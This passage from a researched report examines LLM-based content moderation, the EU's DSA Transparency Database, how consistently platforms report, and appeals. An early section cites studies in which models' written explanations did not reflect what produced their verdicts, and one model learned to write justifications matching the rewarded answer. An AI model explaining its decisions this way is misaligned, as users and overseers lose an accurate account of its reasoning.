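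A written explanation seems more useful, but it may not be faithful, meaning true to what actually produced the decision. Chance and Chang found that different models wrote very similar explanations even when their verdicts differed. This is weak evidence, because their measure of similarity tends to give high values to any two passages on the same subject. Stronger evidence is that when they added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt, words from both definitions appeared in the explanations for both verdicts. "Reclamatory", which had not been prominent in any explanation before, became one of the two most distinctive words in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. The added definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions, and two of the models changed their verdicts for the worse more often than for the better.

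This fits Liu and colleagues' finding at Meta that a model rewarded only for correct verdicts learned to write justifications that matched the expected answer. Neither experiment tests faithfulness directly. A direct test would change one feature of a post, then check whether the verdict changed and whether the explanation mentioned that feature. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, tested whether the verdict changed. They added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, including features of dialect, and some of the hate speech verdicts of four language models flipped. Larger models were more robust. If a model explained a flipped verdict by citing only the rule against hate speech, its explanation would omit the feature that changed the verdict.

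An unfaithful explanation can still help a user, but only if the platform restores the post when the stated reason proves wrong, instead of looking for another reason. A user who is told that a post broke the rule on threats can then show that it contained no threat, even if the model flagged it for a different reason. The explanations that Majumdar and colleagues collected were at least related to the verdicts. When two models agreed about a post, they cited similar parts of Bluesky's policy, and when they disagreed, their citations differed much more.

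The model may also have changed by the time anyone hears the appeal, as when Meta replaced Gemini with Muse Spark. If a new model clears the post, nobody learns why the old one flagged it. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), models' handling of sensitive topics changes over time without documentation. It also differs between models from the same company, with GPT-4.1 refusing in 3.9% of the test responses and GPT-5 in 1.2%. These figures measure what chatbots will discuss, not what platforms remove, but they show how much a change of model can matter.

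To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer would need the post, the version of the model, the exact prompt and the threshold. Palla and colleagues recommend that companies log every change to a prompt and the reason for it, in what they call a "prompt genealogy". They acknowledge that documenting every trivial edit would be a burden, but their own experiment shows that a change of punctuation can alter a verdict, so leaving out trivial edits is risky.

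Users who suspect unequal treatment also need to know what happened to similar posts, and usually only the platform has that information. The arbitrariness that Gomez and colleagues measured is even harder to detect, because it appears only when someone compares the decisions of several models. A user whose post was among the 8.3% would see the same notice as everyone else.

### Dialects and the 77% figure for Arabic

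Errors also vary with the language and dialect of a post. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community the slur targets. The systems did best on a slur against women and worst on one against Black people. On posts containing the latter, almost every model agreed with the community's labels less often than expected by chance. WildGuard, a model built mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

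Current models may do better, because those in the study included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. The task itself was also difficult, because the community members judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know.

The best-known figure about language is the 77% error rate for Facebook's detection of terrorist content in Arabic. It comes from an internal Facebook document of December 2020, which lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the US Congress. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* (October 2021) reports that, according to this document, the algorithms wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. EFF presents the figure as a rate of wrongful deletion, but a flag does not always lead to deletion. A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had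 seen no evidence of such poor performance.

Facebook's staff acknowledged a problem in a document quoted in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021): "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic." The 77% estimate is still disputed. It is now six years old and predates Meta's use of language models.

Other details in the leaked papers give better reasons for concern. Most reviewers of Arabic posts worked in Casablanca, and one document called errors on content from outside North Africa "virtually guaranteed". An appeal to a human reviewer is of little use if the reviewer can't understand the dialect. Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, lost the ability to broadcast live on Facebook over a post in Egyptian Arabic that criticised a cleric. Algorithms flagged the post as promoting terrorism, and human reviewers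 agreed. An internal investigation later found that staff had reviewed a set of his posts and wrongly acted against 90% of them.

Such mistakes can also pass into the software. Facebook barely had enough labelled Arabic content to maintain its classifier, according to the same papers. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, which found that labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets were inaccurate and inconsistent, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke those languages.

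### Human reviewers disagree too

Defenders of automation can reply that moderation decisions have always depended partly on which moderator reviewed the post. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Reddit, where volunteers moderate and some communities publish their logs. It examined 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 mostly political communities, recorded up to November 2022. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same content.

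Many of those disputes involved software, with human moderators often restoring comments that a bot had removed. The paper gives the share of disputes purely between people as both 54% and 8%, so the correct figure is unclear. The overall dispute rate also isn't directly comparable with the rate of disagreement between models, because Gomez and colleagues had every model judge every statement, whereas a Reddit dispute is counted only if a second moderator stepped in.

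In a cleaner comparison by Majumdar and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled posts independently, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement fell to 0.27 when they judged which of two disagreeing models had made the better decision. Many of the posts that good models disagree about also divide people, so replacing the model with a person would not give those posts an obviously correct answer.

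A single model is also more consistent than a large group of reviewers, who vary in experience and get tired. But it repeats its mistakes consistently too. A model that tends to misjudge satire affects every satirist on the platform, whereas a reviewer with the same tendency affects only the posts they review. An appeal to the same model will probably fail for the same reason.

Disagreement between models can therefore be useful. Fasching and Lelkes recommend using several models together, and a platform could send the posts on which they disagree to a person. This would cost more, and it would miss the mistakes that all the models make. In the ToxiGen experiment, shared mistakes were probably the majority for any two models.

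## Europe's public database of moderation decisions

When a platform restricts a post in the European Union, the DSA requires it to give the user a statement of reasons. Most platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened this DSA Transparency Database in September 2023. Over one six-month period, 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion records, about 21 million a day, and marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Many of the records have little to do with speech. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) reports that Google Shopping alone submitted two-thirds of the records from the first 100 days.

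### What platforms must tell users and the public

Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, applies to any company that stores content for its users. It covers removal, demotion, loss of payments and suspension of an account, if the company acts because content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement of reasons must tell the user:

- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
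- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report of illegal content
- whether software found the content or helped to make the decision
- which law or which of the platform's terms the content broke, and why
- how to challenge the decision, whether by a complaint to the platform, through an outside body or in court.

The DSA requires the explanation to be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, and clear enough for users to pursue the available remedies effectively. It sets no benchmark for precision, so in practice each platform decides how much detail to give.

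Platforms do not have to provide a statement for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, which covers much spam. They also do not have to provide one when an authority formally orders them to remove illegal content, so these orders need not appear in the database. Platforms must still count the orders in their transparency reports, which give totals instead of individual decisions.

Under Article 24(5), online platforms other than small companies must send their statements to the Commission "without undue delay". Unlike the user's copy, the public copy omits the ways to challenge the decision, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as relevant only to the user. The public copy also never includes the moderated content.

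### One record, field by field

If a social network's software finds and removes a photograph, the record might look like the invented example below, which uses the main fields in the European Commission's *API and Schema*.

| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Yes |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Yes |
| Term relied on | "Community rules" | Yes |
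| Why the content breaks it | "This content violates our community rules" | Yes |
| Facts and circumstances | "We detected a violation" | Yes |
| Category | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | Yes |
| Also illegal? | (blank) | No |
| Link to the rule | (blank) | No |
| Type of content | Image | Yes |
| Language | (blank) | No |
| Date posted | 3 March 2026 | Yes |
| Date restricted | 3 March 2026 | Yes |
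| Countries | All EU countries | Yes |
| What prompted the decision | Own voluntary initiative | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Yes |
| Platform's reference code | A8841 | Yes |

Every required field is filled in, but the record doesn't show what was in the photograph or which rule it broke. Only the platform can match the reference code to the photograph. The schema also has no field for the model's name, its score or the threshold.

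There are good reasons not to publish the content of removed posts, since a public archive would spread private photographs and abuse images again. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) cites the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen's view that a more ambitious database would have included web addresses or other identifiers where possible. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers ask the largest platforms for data that the public can't see, but researchers have met many obstacles in trying to use it.

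In one field of the record, the platform states whether detection was automated. In another, it states whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. "Partially automated" is hard to interpret. If a person once approved a hash and software has deleted every matching file since then, one platform might call the deletions fully automated and another partially automated.

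### Platform rules and the law

*Automated Transparency* (2024) examined 131 million records from November 2023 and found that platforms cited their own terms instead of a law in more than 99.8% of them, according to Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*.

Some of that 99.8% of restricted content may also have been illegal. Fraud and threats usually break a platform's terms as well as the law, and a platform that cites its terms needn't work out which of 27 countries' laws apply. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that LinkedIn and Pinterest say they report content that breaks both the law and their terms as a breach of their terms. A platform can use an optional field to add that the content was also illegal, but of the eight large social media platforms in the study, only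 Snapchat did so systematically, in 29% of cases.

When a platform bases a decision on its terms, this can also hide informal pressure from a government. The platform should record that someone notified it of the post, but it may leave the notifier's identity blank.

### The first audits

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. TikTok submitted more than half of them and marked 92% of its records as fully automated from detection to decision.

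X's records were hard to believe. According to them, X had restricted only illegal content, always on the day the user posted it and never with the help of software. X classified 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images. Yet X acknowledged automated moderation in its transparency report. Papaevangelou and Votta, summarising the audit, point out that the report also listed more than 2 million actions, whereas X had sent the database only 466,000 records.

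Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. But in its transparency reports for April to September 2023, Meta stated that automated systems had removed 46.7 million pieces of content on Facebook (94% of removals) and 75.1 million on Instagram (98%). The two sources cover mostly different months, but such a sudden change of practice is unlikely. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found that the shares in the two sources matched only if they counted partially and fully automated decisions together.

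Other records were uninformative. YouTube added a keyword to 83% of its records, but the keyword was always "other". Pinterest and LinkedIn always chose "other" as the type of content. None of the eight platforms reported any restrictions on payments, although Article 17 covers such restrictions.

Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million records from the first four months. They used the same eight platforms and starting date, so most of their records were also in the 353 million, and the two studies do not independently confirm each other. They focused more on where decisions applied and how long they took. Platforms applied 99% of decisions across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported restrictions limited to particular countries.

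Automated decisions were usually faster. For TikTok decisions that applied only in France, where it relied more on manual detection, the median time was over 30 days. This is weak evidence that automation works better, because platforms may automate the easy cases and leave the difficult ones to people. None of the platforms filled in the language field, so the researchers couldn't use the database to check whether platforms treat speakers of smaller languages worse.

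### Two accounts of the same six months

In July 2025 the Commission introduced a common template for transparency reports and adjusted the database to match it. This let researchers compare the reports with the database by computer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci did so for the second half of 2025, using 630 million records from the same eight platforms.

The next table gives the number of actions, in millions, that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms and conditions. The two columns should be roughly equal.

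| Platform | Database | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| YouTube (ads) | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| X | none | 20.9 |

YouTube reported almost 180 times as many actions on users' content as it sent to the database, and Snapchat and LinkedIn reported nearly 30 times as many. X sent no records of this kind, because it submits only decisions based on illegality. In other cases, the database contained more actions than the platform's transparency report. It included 1.76 million Snapchat actions that followed a notice of illegal content, but Snapchat's report listed 2,961.

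Nobody outside the companies knows why the figures differ. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci suggest errors in reporting, different ways of counting and different interpretations of the rules as possible causes, but they can't tell which source is more accurate. The exemption for spam may explain part of the gap, since platforms have to report on their moderation of spam but don't have to provide a statement of reasons for each removal. The exemption is unlikely to explain why X's records are missing altogether.

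The delay between making a decision and reporting it to the Commission also varied. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually sent records on the day of the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days. X's was 30.9 days, and on 52 days it sent nothing. X claimed to have acted on nearly all the content on the day it appeared, with practically no automation, a claim the audit calls implausible.

Facebook and Instagram still marked no decisions as fully automated, although their transparency reports described extensive automation. The label matters more now that Meta has begun to replace human reviewers with LLMs. Unless Meta starts using the label, the database won't show how many of Meta's decisions were made without human review.

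About three-quarters of Facebook's records, roughly 138 million in six months, concern accounts. Many of those accounts were probably fake, but the records alone don't distinguish them from accounts like that of Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal whom Meta banned by mistake.

### What the published accuracy figures mean

Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. The table shows the overall figures for the second half of 2025 that Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected. The last column is calculated from the other three. If a system has accuracy A, precision P and recall R on a set of posts, the share of those posts that are violations is (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R).

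| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
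| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

Facebook's systems missed almost half of all violations, yet their accuracy rounds to 1.00. Suppose again that 5,000 of a million posts break the rules. With Facebook's precision and recall, a system would catch 2,600 violations, miss 2,400 and wrongly flag about 108 permitted posts. It would classify 99.75% of the posts correctly, because so few break the rules.

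YouTube's figures are an extreme case. They imply that about 10,800 of every million items were violations and that the system caught 16 of them. A program that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy. YouTube's system probably does much better in practice, and the recall of 0.0015 may come from an unusual way of measuring it.

TikTok's figures have the opposite problem. If all three come from the same set of posts, about 96% of those posts were violations, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.96, almost as high as TikTok's 0.976. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least about 0.89, and the accuracy it reported is lower. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems or countries. The platforms evidently measured different things, so the table can't show which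 one moderates best.

Even Meta's own figures are hard to reconcile. Its European figures show a precision of 0.96 on Facebook and 0.97 on Instagram, which means that 3% to 4% of automated removals were mistakes. Its worldwide estimates for July to September 2025 were "more than 90%" and "more than 87%". The European figures cover automated systems in a smaller group of countries, which may explain the difference. But a European user can't tell whether the chance of a wrongful removal is closer to one in 30 or one in ten.

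The largest platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 languages and X for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest did not break them down by either. The requirement does not cover Arabic, Turkish or other languages that many people in Europe speak but that are not official EU languages.

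### Vague reasons and the search for the exact rule

To judge whether a particular removal was right, a user needs the written reasons more than error rates, and those reasons are often very thin. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 real records, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, no text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading this was true of 24. One platform had written only "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts. The best explanation was for a browser extension that the platform removed for requesting two named permissions it did not use.

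The sample is small, almost all of it comes from one day, and a language model graded the records before Brandes checked the grades. Larger studies have found similar results. Ranucci and colleagues cite research by Groesch and others (2025), which found that nearly half of the platforms examined gave no meaningful information beyond the required category.

Brandes looked only at the database, so users may receive better explanations than the public does. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint by a German civil rights organisation, argues that platforms must tell users which aspect of their content is at issue and the facts behind the decision. But several of the people Meta banned by mistake received no such explanation.

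Some researchers have used language models to find the rule missing from a statement of reasons. According to Ranucci and colleagues, Aspromonte and others (2024) had the models explain statements by retrieving relevant sections of a platform's terms. Eßer and Spanakis (2025) tried to match TikTok's statements to individual clauses and labelled 100 statements by hand to test the method. They found that both the statements and the clauses were often very broad, so users might learn little even from a correct match.

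Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort passages from the terms of 31 large services into the database's categories. The catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", accounted for 21% of the labels and was the only one that appeared for every service.

Their most convincing evidence is the list of categories itself. Nudity and prohibited goods fall under the catch-all category, although the list also has separate categories for unsafe products and the protection of minors. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform that chooses the catch-all gives a vague but true reason. The labels from GPT-4.1 are weaker evidence, because the model had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.43 when compared with one human annotator on 75 passages.

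Better models would more reliably find a clause that fits the statement, but they couldn't establish that the platform had applied that clause when it removed the post. A match might help a user write an appeal, but it would be a reconstruction, with the same weakness as an explanation that an LLM writes after reaching its verdict.

### What a fuller record would contain

Brandes proposes a standard for records of decisions in doubtful cases. The record must be true, and a person who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. If nobody can work through it again, the record must include the reason. Brandes borrows partly from American administrative law, in which courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later.

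Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, all of which a record should answer. The Commission's schema has room for full answers to four of them: who decided, on what material, under which rule and with what result. It partly covers two others. It has no field for why the case was doubtful, what the decision depends on, whether someone could repeat it, or how to challenge it. The last omission matters less, because the user's own copy must contain that information.

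A platform could hardly publish everything needed to work through an automated decision again, but it could keep the material and show it to whoever hears an appeal. Doing so for 21 million decisions a day would be expensive. But Brandes's standard is meant only for cases that a rule doesn't settle mechanically, so it would exclude most exact copies of known files. A platform might reserve it for account bans and posts on which its models disagree.

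The proposal is untested in practice. Brandes, its author, tried it on three invented cases and offers no evidence that organisations would adopt it or make better decisions if they did. The cases did show the limits of checking records automatically. The basic check accepted a record that was almost entirely blank, and a record with false information passed all four of Brandes's checks.

That result also limits what the Commission can gain from automatically checking transparency reports before publication, as Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci recommend. Such checks would catch missing figures and wrong language codes, but not an automated decision that a platform had called manual. To detect that, someone has to compare the platform's claim with another source.

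### What the database has made visible

The database has made it possible to compare platforms' transparency reports with another source. Papaevangelou and Votta argue that the database brought X's contradictory claims to light, and that the Commission may be able to use them in its proceedings against the company. Nobody could have noticed from a transparency report alone that Meta never labels a decision fully automated, or that millions of YouTube's reported actions have no matching record.

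Researchers had described the problems with X's data by early 2024, but in the second half of 2025 X was still labelling almost all the restricted content as synthetic media and almost all its decisions as manual. Some of these failures need no new law, because platforms that leave out required information are breaking existing rules, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Others, such as the confusion over partial automation, call for clearer definitions.

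Researchers also have limited time to check the data, because the European Commission moves the daily files from its public download page to internal storage after 18 months. Unless it changes this policy, it will remove the first files from the second half of 2025 in late December 2026.

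## Appeals in the EU, inside the platform and outside it

When a platform removes a post, an EU user can complain to the platform under Article 20 of the DSA or take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21. National regulators have certified nine such bodies, including Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes a dispute over a Czech photographer's artistic nude, which Facebook removed even though a blur covered both nipples, as Meta's rules require.

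An automated system probably removed the photograph. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), such systems carried out 94% of Facebook's removals for nudity and sexual activity in the EU in the first half of 2025, but only 15% of removals for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement.

### The complaint to the platform

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. They can complain about the same restrictions that require a statement of reasons, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform left it up. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give reasons for the outcome and tell the user about the outside bodies.

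The photographer's argument was that the rules allow blurred nudes, but Meta's complaint form had no space for it. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced the preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Users could appeal, but they couldn't explain why a decision was wrong or attach evidence, such as a document proving that they owned a Facebook page they had lost.

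Kitson's (2026) *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta faced a fine that could have exceeded €12 billion. Meta offered to change its systems instead. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* states that the Commission made the commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out.

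The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that people who appeal will get a text box for their explanation and will be able to attach up to three files. People who report illegal content will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of having to give a legal explanation, and Meta will stop urging them to consult a lawyer first.

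The text box will help most when the important facts are not in the post itself. A reviewer can see a blur without an explanation, but may not know that the author of a post containing a slur belongs to the group the slur targets. Whether the explanation helps also depends on who or what reads it, which the published commitments don't specify.

Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), quotes Martha Dimitratou, the founder of Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship. The organisation has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, over 360 of them in EU countries. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

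The Commission replied to Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. The commitments concern only specific provisions, and the Commission will keep monitoring Meta and may open new proceedings. The reply doesn't answer Dimitratou's question. The Commission has no other open case about how Meta moderates content or handles complaints.

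### How much a person has to do

Article 20 requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of ...". Software may still remove the photograph on its own.

A reviewer who opens the photograph and compares it with the nudity rule clearly satisfies this requirement. A system that rejects complaints by itself probably doesn't, even if staff check a sample of its decisions a month later. A system is harder to judge if a language model reads the complaint, recommends a result and drafts the reasons, and a person only has to approve them. Someone who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour is involved in every decision but isn't really making them. EU privacy regulators interpret similar wording in data protection law to require more than token involvement by a person with the authority to change the result, but Article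 20 itself sets no such test.

The number of complaints limits how much attention each one can get. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025, when Meta decided 15.3 million European complaints on Facebook and Instagram combined. If a person spent two minutes on each, Meta would need about 600 full-time reviewers. If the new explanations and attachments raised the average to ten minutes, it would need about 3,000. Meta could afford either, but the difference gives it a strong reason to have a model read the complaints instead.

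Outsiders can rarely tell which arrangement a platform uses. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the 2024/2025 audit reports required by the DSA and found that complaint handling under Article 20 was among the duties that received the most negative opinions.

### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, by Maynard's count. The table gives figures for some of the services and combines the separate totals for Facebook and Instagram in one row.

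| Service | Complaints | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 12% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 94% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

A seller on a shopping service may win an appeal by supplying a missing document or correcting a product description. In such cases the original decision may have been right at the time, so the high rates for these services do not necessarily mean that first decisions were careless.

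YouTube's low rate is also hard to interpret. Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning. Platforms reported 1.65 million such suspensions, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. YouTube may receive an unusual number of unfounded complaints, or it may be unusually quick to judge complaints unfounded.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

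TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that people appealed against. The error rate across all its decisions may differ because, as with YouTube's appeals in 2020, people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 50,000 of the removals, or 5%, are mistakes. If 30% of the wronged users appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 15,000 justified complaints and 19,000 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 44% of the decisions under appeal. If the platform then makes its form so tedious that only 10% of the wronged users complete it, while the others complain as often as before, the reviewer would reverse only 21%. The lower reversal rate would make the platform look more accurate, even though it makes as many mistakes as before.

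The relationship can be written as

s / (1 − s) = e / (1 − e) × a / b

where s is the share of appeals that succeed, e is the platform's error rate, a is the share of wronged users who appeal, and b is the share of other users who appeal. Platforms publish s, but outsiders don't know a and b, so they can't calculate e. The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right, which no real reviewer is.

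Meta's new text box could change all of these quantities. It might encourage more people to appeal, with good or bad cases, and it might help reviewers recognise the good ones. A rise in reversals after March 2027 would therefore not show that Meta was removing more permitted posts.

The success rate also depends on which appeals are counted. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 153 appeals by people who had reported content. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classified 144 as invalid because they didn't contest a decision on an earlier report. Less than 1% of all the appeals succeeded, but 11% of the valid ones did.

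Appeals can still give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal, and it is very unlikely that every wronged user appealed. If the 97.6% precision that TikTok reported for its automated systems held for all 258.7 million actions that Trujillo and colleagues list for the second half of 2025, only about 6.2 million of them were mistakes.

Some of those reversals may concern decisions made before July or other kinds of decisions, such as a refusal to remove a reported post. TikTok may also have restored some posts that did break its rules. If these possibilities don't explain the gap, TikTok's precision was lower than it reported.

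### Taking the dispute outside

Article 21 lets users choose any certified body that covers their platform, language and type of dispute. They don't have to go to court, but they still can. Platforms bear the costs, and users pay nothing or a nominal fee. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, mentions a small filing fee at OPVT, Hungary's official body. Appeals Centre Europe charges users nothing to submit a dispute.

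Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. A user fills in a short form in one of seven languages, and staff check that the dispute is within the body's scope. They then ask the platform for the disputed content. If the platform provides it, they judge whether the platform followed its own rules and the exceptions to them, taking human rights into account. They send the decision to the user and the platform.

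The platform has 30 days to send the content. If it doesn't, Appeals Centre Europe may make a default decision, ruling for the user without reviewing the content. If the disputed post is still online, staff can sometimes review it through the user's link.

Decisions took 65 days on average, within the 90 days that the DSA normally allows. The Czech photographer submitted the dispute in December 2025. Appeals Centre Europe overturned Meta's decision and recommended restoring the picture for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026. That delay may have been tolerable for an art photograph, but for a post about an election the following week, a successful appeal would come too late to be of much use.

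Appeals Centre Europe received 177 eligible disputes in April 2025 and 1,595 in March 2026. Over those 12 months it received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, and made just over 10,200 decisions. The next table divides the eligible disputes by what the user wanted, leaving out the 1% that concerned pages and groups. Some of the numbers are approximate.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Platform overturned after review | Default decisions |
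|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore their own post | 2,000 | 590 | 52% | 1,200 |
| Remove someone else's post | 4,800 | 2,160 | 63% | 1,100 |
| Restore an account | 5,500 | under 150 | 35% | 5,000 |

Overall, Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform in 59% of the cases in which it reviewed the content. But 72% of all its decisions were default decisions. If these count as defeats for the platform, users won 88% of the time.

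Reports often combine users' wins by default with their wins after a review. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* says that users won more than three-quarters of cases in an earlier period, including those in which the platform sent nothing. Maynard found that 85.5% of the outside disputes decided in late 2025 went against the platform, and suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage or that platforms may judge themselves too generously. Default decisions probably explain much of the 85.5% figure.

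The 59% isn't an error rate either, because users chose which decisions to dispute and platforms then supplied the content for only some of them. Organisations also submit disputes in bulk. Almost half of the reviewed disputes about posts left online came from three groups that campaign against hate speech or work on media and online safety, and the platforms lost 68% of those. Without these groups, the platforms would have lost about 58% of the disputes about posts left online instead of 63%.

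One of the groups, digiQ in Slovakia, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most of the cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that nobody at the platform had assessed. They are good evidence that such posts stay online, but they don't show how much Slovak hate speech the platforms miss, because digiQ chose the cases.

Very few people use the outside bodies. The largest platforms reported 14,989 outside disputes in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Many users have probably never heard of these bodies. Platforms have to tell users about them, but Appeals Centre Europe sees no progress in how clearly they do so. In August 2025 TikTok told a network of the bodies that it expected to improve this by the end of the year. The network asked again in December and received no reply.

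### Why suspended accounts seldom get a review

Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these disputes quickly became its most common type. Most end in default decisions. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms for the last piece of content that led to an account suspension. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, even though the user has provided all the details they had agreed were enough. Sometimes they send only the user's profile bio. In other cases they argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, which Appeals Centre Europe disputes.

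Some of the difficulty may be real. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems and reconstruct an account's history. Most of the eligible suspensions also concerned the platforms' rules on accounts, not a particular type of content. If software suspends an account because it behaves like a fake one, there may be no final post to send. A reviewer would need the signals the software relied on, and wouldn't get them by requesting one piece of content.

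Users can win by default whether or not they broke the rules. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of the few suspensions it could review. For instance, it upheld TikTok's suspension of a Dutch user who had praised someone for throwing a brick into an apartment. These cases may not be typical, but they suggest that many of the 5,000 users who won by default had broken the rules. A platform would probably bring back many offenders if it restored all of those accounts, but ignoring every default decision also keeps out users it banned by mistake.

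Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material, so it can't help with several of the kinds of ban that Meta's users have complained about most. Camille Hanson, whom Meta banned under its fraud rules, could have submitted a dispute from Portugal, but would most likely have received a default decision.

### Decisions that platforms can ignore

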